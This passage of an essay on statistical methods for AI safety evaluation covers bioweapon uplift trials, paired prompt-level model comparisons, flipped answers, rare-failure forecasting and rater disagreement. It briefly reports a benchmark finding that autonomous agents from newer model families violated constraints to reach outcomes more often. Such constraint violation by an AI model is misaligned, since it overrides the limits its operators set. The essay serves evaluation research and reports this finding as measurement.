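The last interval is wide enough that the models' effect on the odds could be five times as large for someone a standard deviation above average in nonverbal reasoning as for someone a standard deviation below, or less than a sixth as large. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial. That timing matters less than it would for a measure of chatbot use, since eight weeks with a chatbot probably don't change anybody's reasoning score much. But only 127 people took the test, and the results leave out most of those who had quit.

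### Novices at a computer

Language models made a much bigger difference in a study that needed no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

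That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large gain, at roughly three and a half times the original rate. The interval for the odds ratio is well above 1. The contrast with the laboratory trial may mean that it is easier to help people answer biology questions than do laboratory work, though the two studies also differed in their participants and measures.

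The study had two designs. The 47 participants with a technical background mostly did one task each, in one condition. The other ten worked on many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. Repeated switching can in principle separate lasting differences between people's responses from noise, but ten people are too few to show how much responses vary in a wider population.

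Zhang and colleagues plot the average score for each group's top half as well as for the whole group, which is unusual for an uplift study. This is useful, but the top half includes far more people than the one in a thousand who might matter in a real attack.

Language models' scores when working alone are a better clue to what a skilled user could achieve than the average score of novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with models averaged 25%, while the best model alone got 49%. A novice who copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice the group's average. That average partly reflects how badly people used the models, and a determined attacker might use them better.

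### A threshold for the average

The name of Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, suggests a count of people who pass a danger threshold. In fact the main threshold applies to the difference between group averages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Gupta and colleagues tested their framework on a model before its release, with 527 usable "red teams", non-experts who played an attacker and wrote a plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans. In each of the four domains, one group of about 45 planned with a search engine and another with the model. A third group used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which had involved the model.

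Under the framework, the model provides "material uplift" if, on at least one of these measures, the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures and the average rises by at least 10% of the measure's range. Both new and revised plans must meet these conditions. By this standard, the model provided material uplift in one domain. Its developers changed it before wider deployment, and it no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

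The framework would find no uplift in the earlier example, because it requires the average to rise by 10 points and the average doesn't rise. The significance test for new plans, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, wouldn't detect the difference either. It in effect checks whether a random person from one group tends to outscore a random person from the other, and with two bell curves centred on 50, either person is equally likely to score higher.

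Experts also estimated each plan's chance of success as a percentage, and the objection to averages is weaker for this measure. If those estimates were accurate, their average would be the share of plans expected to succeed, which is what matters to victims. But under the 10% rule, the framework wouldn't count a rise in that average from 1% to 10% as material, because it is only nine points on a scale of 100, even though it would mean ten times as many successful attacks.

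Some of the secondary criteria do use shares, such as whether experts rated at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level instruction. But these criteria cover only the people who had the model, so they can't show what it added.

The comparison of revised plans has a separate weakness. The third group had both access to the model and a second day to work on their plans, and no group got a second day without the model. Some of the improvement may come from revisiting the plans.

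Every plan has several expert scores, so Gupta and colleagues could count how many plans in each group scored above a given level. This would be easy to add to the published results, but with groups of 45 the counts would be small. Even with the wider spread in the earlier example, there is more than a one in three chance that nobody in a group of 45 would score above 80.

### The best score is a poor guide

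One response is to look only at the best participant. If one novice with a language model does far better than anybody without one, that seems to be what matters for safety.

But the best score depends heavily on luck. In a group of 50 people whose scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the group average will nearly always be between 47 and 53, while the best score could easily be anywhere from 65 to 83. The best score also tends to rise with the size of the group, averaging about 72 among 50 people and 80 among 500. Gupta and colleagues compare the model group's new plans with those of two groups who had only a search engine, so the controls would tend to have the best plan if the model had no effect.

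A less extreme measure, such as the score that the top tenth of people exceed, varies less by chance. Its standard error is still about 1.7 times that of the average, so comparing it between groups takes about three times as many participants as comparing averages. As with subgroups, researchers would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that statistical power and formal tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how the AI system changes what people do. Closely observing a few people can reveal how a successful novice used a chatbot, which a success rate can't. But such observation doesn't show how many others would succeed, or whether that novice would have managed without the chatbot.

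### Volunteers and last year's models

Participants in uplift trials also aren't attackers. Those in the laboratory trial worked for an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anybody for help. Forty per cent of those with access to language models never uploaded an image to them. A determined attacker might spend years on the project and learn to use the tools properly. But the trial also simplified some of the work and supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so it is hard to say whether its success rates are lower or higher than real attackers' would be.

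Novices may not be the greatest concern, because a modest gain is most likely to carry someone over a threshold if they are already close to it. Gupta and colleagues exclude trained scientists because they could already plan an attack without help. In a 2026 post for the evaluation group METR, one of the laboratory trial's co-authors calls for trials of expert teams, which are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define.

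The models in these studies are also out of date. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. Much more capable models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, and a null result from 2025 can't put an upper limit on the risk from later models.

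Forecasters nonetheless expect slow change. After learning the results, those surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% success in the model group if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models' usefulness the first time and may have overcorrected, particularly as AI systems have tended to improve on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. But if a future trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

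The obvious remedy is to repeat the trials. METR's post suggests running them about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that cost was fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would be fairly cheap. This schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has publicly released the model's weights.

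### What a misuse trial should publish

Following *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) would improve most uplift trials. The paper recommends that researchers report effects with confidence intervals, decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and name the subgroups they will compare. It also recommends testing those subgroups with interaction terms, stating when a trial is too small to do so, and sharing anonymous data on each participant.

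Misuse trials should report the share of people above a danger threshold and the scores of the top tenth, although the guidelines don't specifically call for either. Other researchers could calculate both from a table of individual scores and group assignments. Such a table doesn't show how anyone did the task, so researchers can publish it while keeping plans and chat logs private.

The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers claim a new effect. That is sensible when a company claims that its product makes people more productive, but it could backfire in a misuse trial, where an effect is evidence of danger. The stricter standard makes real dangers easier to miss, and a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting them.

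Equivalence testing, which the guidelines suggest, is better suited to safety. Researchers first state the largest increase they would tolerate, then try to show that the true increase is smaller. A small trial can't pass by failing to find an increase, because its confidence interval will be too wide. If the true success rate in the laboratory trial were 6.6% in both groups, researchers would need about 220 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 6.6 percentage points. That is almost three times as many people as they had.

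## When the unit is a prompt

Trials on people are slow and expensive, and most record each person's outcome with only one system. Tests on prompts avoid both problems. A company can send the same prompt to its old and new models without the first answer affecting the second, whereas in a crossover trial the effects of the first system can carry over. The company can also send the prompt to each model many times. Because a model's output is partly random, it may answer safely nine times and dangerously the tenth.

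Let p₀ be the chance that the old model gives an unsafe answer to a particular prompt, and p₁ the chance that the new model does. The individual effect on that prompt is p₁ − p₀. With enough runs, the company can estimate both chances as precisely as it likes. The experiment therefore identifies the effect on every prompt tested and the share of those prompts that the new model handles worse.

### Twenty failures each

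Suppose a company runs both models once on the same 1,000 prompts, and each gives 20 unsafe answers.

| Which model answered unsafely | Same failures | Half in common | None in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Old model only | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| New model only | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 980 | 970 | 960 |

The failure rate is 2% for both models in every column. Someone who sees only the rates can't tell whether the new model fails on the same 20 prompts as the old one or on 20 different ones. The company can tell because it has both models' answers to every prompt, just as the researchers had readings of the same mammograms with and without AI.

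A prompt can't suffer, so replacing a failure on one prompt with a failure on another isn't bad in itself. The change matters if the new failures are more serious or more common in real use. A model that stops helping people pirate software but starts giving bad advice to people in crisis has become more dangerous, even if its failure rate is still 2%. Customers who built safeguards around the old failures will also be unprepared for the new ones.

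In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) give a real example of how overall refusal rates can mislead. They gave 19 models 141 biology prompts, some harmless and some risky. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the two kinds apart but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

With one run per prompt, though, the last column of the table may reflect only chance. If each model had a 2% chance of answering any given prompt unsafely, about 20 prompts would fail with only the old model, about 20 with only the new one, and on average 0.4 with both. The company would seem to have fixed 20 faults and introduced 20 others, even though the risk on every prompt was unchanged.

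Running each prompt 50 times with each model would show whether the failures are consistent or random. If they are consistent, the 20 repaired prompts will fail nearly every time with the old model and hardly ever with the new one. If they are random, each prompt will fail about once in 50 runs with either model, and very few will fail more than five times. A company can also compare the old model with itself to see how many differences arise by chance, a check that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test.

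Random failures can also make a new model look safer than it is. Companies retest the prompts that the old model failed. If those failures were random, the new model will pass about 98% of these prompts, but so would the old model on a second try. A fair retest therefore runs both models again.

### Splitting the variation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variation in a model's scores into variation between prompts and variation between runs of the same prompt. If a company runs each of n prompts K times, the variance of the model's average score is:

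[Var(between prompts) + average Var(between runs) / K] / n

Running each prompt more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding prompts also reduces the error from variation between prompts. Suppose a company can collect 50,000 answers from a model, and the model's pass rates on individual prompts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The standard error of the average pass rate is 0.22 percentage points with one run on each of 50,000 prompts, and 0.93 points with fifty runs on each of 1,000 prompts.

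One run per prompt is therefore best for estimating an average, but the company needs repeated runs to estimate effects on individual prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that shallow testing substantially underestimates risk. The warning is fair for a single prompt, since a prompt that fails 2% of the time will usually pass a single test. But one run on each of many prompts still gives an unbiased estimate of the average.

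Repeated runs also reveal how much effects vary from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, the company subtracts the old model's failure rate over K runs from the new model's. The variance of these differences includes some luck, which the company can estimate from how much runs of the same prompt disagree, and then remove:

Var(effect) = Var(observed differences) − [average Var(old runs) + average Var(new runs)] / K

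An ordinary trial on people can only put bounds on this variance. With prompts, two runs per model are enough to estimate it.

The remaining obstacle is the number of runs required. A company needs about 23,500 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one prompt's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### The paired standard error

Some prompts are hard for every model. If an analyst treats the two models' scores as separate samples, these differences in difficulty count as error, as differences between people do in an ordinary trial. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and using the spread of the differences:

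standard error = √[Var(s₁ − s₀) / n] = √{[Var(s₁) + Var(s₀) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₀)] / n}

Here s₁ and s₀ are the new and old models' scores on a prompt. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of prompts would.

In the example with 20 failures each, the unpaired standard error is 0.63 percentage points. The paired standard error is about the same if the models share no failures, 0.45 points if they share half, and zero if they share all 20. By the rule of three, the new model could even then introduce failures on up to 0.3% of prompts like these, so a standard error of zero doesn't prove that the models are equally safe.

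Pairing removes differences in difficulty between prompts from the error term, leaving chance and differences in how the new model affects each prompt. The argument against averages is literally correct here, because varying effects are part of the error, but the company has the data to separate them from chance.

Evaluation reports often fall short of this standard. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software tool for comparing models, notes that researchers have largely reported scores without error bars. The standard errors they do report are typically 40% to 60% too small, according to a 2026 study by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. One common mistake is to treat related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated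 this way.

Some recent safety evaluations do use pairing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family, and both paired confidence intervals exclude zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models by treating prompts as random effects, as the laboratory trial did with participants' skill.

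Pairing shows what happens when one model replaces another, but not which change in training was responsible. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore compares two experimental models that differ only in their safety training, as well as two production models that differ in many ways.

Pairing also changes how many prompts a company needs to show that a new model is no worse. Let d be the share of prompts on which the models disagree and m the largest increase in failures the company would tolerate. If the true rates are equal, the number of prompts that gives an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of m is:

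n ≈ 7.85 × d / m²

For a tolerance of half a percentage point, that is about 12,600 prompts if the models share no failures and 6,300 if they share half.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to run more cheaply performs as well as the original. None came with a tolerance stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. The developers must have had those results to calculate the averages, but they didn't report them.

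### Answers that flip

Compressed models drew attention to this problem because they are supposed to behave like the originals. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The two kinds of flip nearly cancel out even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. For instance, if a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and compression changes 4% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones, then it loses 24 right answers and changes 48 wrong ones. If half of those 48 become right, accuracy does not change.

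Singh's survey of public test results suggests that this is common. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median share of flipped answers was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but some answers had flipped in 128 of these.

Updating a model can also cause flips, but when models answer partly at random, some flips happen by chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) borrows a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli asked two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by a net 1.6 percentage points, with reliable improvement on 11.0% of questions and reliable deterioration on 10.3%. A comparison of single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes,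 and a quarter of the changes it flagged weren't reliable.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a larger test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 questions 50 times. They counted a change as reliable if it was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. When they randomly swapped the version labels, almost no changes met both criteria. The table shows the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

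| Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

Each of the nine comparisons between versions included both reliable gains and reliable losses. Single answers were again a poor guide. Comparing one answer from each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of 202 reliable losses, and a change from wrong to right in 10.

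These results are about ability, not safety. Flips may also be rarer on other tests, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose ones where the models scored neither very high nor very low. Their 20-point threshold would be far too coarse for safety. If a prompt's chance of producing a dangerous answer rose from zero to 2%, the rise would fall below the threshold, and 50 runs would produce no dangerous answers about a third of the time.

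If a company could predict which answers would get worse, it could send those prompts to the old model, much as it could leave beginners on an old version of a product. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict this for small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Low confidence in the new model's answer was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions, but other signs often added more on harder mathematics and programming.

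Rewording a prompt can matter as much as changing the model. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a test of 370 requests, each in five forms. Rewording barely changed most models' average rate of unsafe answers, but it changed which requests got them. The share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one form was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share for the standard wording. Repeating the standard wording five times, at the least random setting, added no failures, so the extra failures came from the wording and not from chance over more attempts. A company that tests only one wording has tested, for each request, just one of the prompts it cares about.

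### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If a test finds no unsafe answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate but treats every safe answer alike. Some of those answers may have come from prompts that fail once in a hundred runs, and others from prompts that fail once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

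They first estimate each prompt's chance p of producing the behaviour, either from repeated runs or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They then look at the riskiest prompts, because much of the danger often comes from them. As the number of prompts n grows, so does the highest p among them. Jones and colleagues found that this growth roughly follows a straight line:

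−log(−log p) = A + B × log n

They fit A and B to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line to larger n. In the invented example below, a company has tested 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1% have at least a 0.1% chance of failure, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. Because the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor, here 1.5, each time n grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | −log p (natural logarithm) | Chance of failure for the riskiest prompt |
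|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

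A tenfold error is the difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk, so these forecasts are better for raising an alarm than for declaring a model safe. They also depend on only ten prompts, and nobody has checked them at the scale of billions of queries. The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when one fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme behaviour in 12 models and finds that the estimates vary substantially with the choice of prompts.

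Estimating a very small chance of failure by rerunning a prompt takes many runs. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have a 95% chance of showing no failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a chance from 500 runs. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration by giving less weight to answers that the copy is more likely to produce than the original.

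How risk is spread across prompts also affects what a company should do about it. The average risk is the same whether one prompt in 10,000 always fails or every prompt fails once in 10,000 runs. In the first case, the company can try to find the prompt and fix it, but anyone who finds it first can use it every time. In the second, there is no particular prompt to fix, and a persistent attacker will eventually succeed with any prompt.

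### When raters disagree

Someone has to decide whether an answer is unsafe, and people disagree. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses raters' preferences using potential outcomes. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is which answer a rater prefers. Every rater has a potential choice for every pair of answers, but researchers see only the few choices the rater actually makes.

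Companies use these choices to train reward models, which score answers during training. The standard formula gives answers A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), and assumes that:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives each answer the same reward for everybody. Suppose 90% of raters mildly prefer answer A to answer B, choosing it 60% of the time. The other 10% think A is harmful and choose it only 5% of the time. Overall, raters choose A 54.5% of the time, so it gets the higher reward. But if the company fitted the formula to each group separately, the minority's preference for B would be about seven times as strong as the majority's preference for A. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a model trained on average preferences may serve such groups badly.

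The same 54.5% could also come from raters who are all nearly indifferent. To distinguish the two cases, a company can ask the same people to judge many similar pairs and see whether some consistently reject answers like A. In practice, often at most one person rates each pair, so the company doesn't collect the data needed to separate differences between raters from differences between answers.

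Another problem arises when people rate answers to their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon is good in medical answers, although most patients would dislike it. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents this error, but experts and patients would still have different tastes.

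*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI models that grade essays and found that their strictness shifted in all five version changes it examined. A company that scores its old model with last year's AI judge and its new model with this year's may therefore mistake a stricter judge for a more dangerous model. It can avoid this by rescoring both models' answers with the same judge.

### Simulated users

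If both models can be given the same prompt, perhaps both can be tested on the same simulated person. A company could ask a language model to play a 40-year-old beginner, show this simulated user both versions of a product and record both outcomes. The company could then calculate an individual effect for every simulated user.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines whether such simulations get even the average effect right. The researchers, who work at Spotify, used an archive of real experiments from the website Upworthy. They found that the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on humans, so a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as about 4.

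They closed the gap by using human data to learn how real outcomes relate to simulated ones. This correction assumes that once we know a person's characteristics and simulated outcome, knowing which version they got does not further help predict their real outcome. It also assumes that the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Nobody can fully check these assumptions for a new product without testing it on people, so Persson and colleagues call simulated A/B tests "correct only by assumption".

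Language models can simulate realistic responses without accurately estimating a treatment's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. Three language models predicted individual responses almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in the average effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated responses more realistic but the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The models were small or old, and newer ones may do better.

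Individual effects pose a harder problem, because a simulated user represents a type of person, not a particular one. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the age, income, region and other characteristics of real participants in a Bank of England survey. The simulated answers matched the survey's overall results quite well, but matched individual participants' answers rather weakly. The model would get the same instructions for two people with the same profile, even if one had just lost a job. At best, the difference between a simulated user's two outcomes estimates the average effect on people who share that profile.

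A more detailed profile would help, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. Suppose one simulator predicts that an update will change nobody's outcome, like update A, and another predicts equal numbers of gains and losses, like update B. Both predict an average effect of zero, so a trial on real people that confirmed this average couldn't show which simulator was right about the share harmed. A repeated crossover trial could show this, but only for quick, reversible effects.
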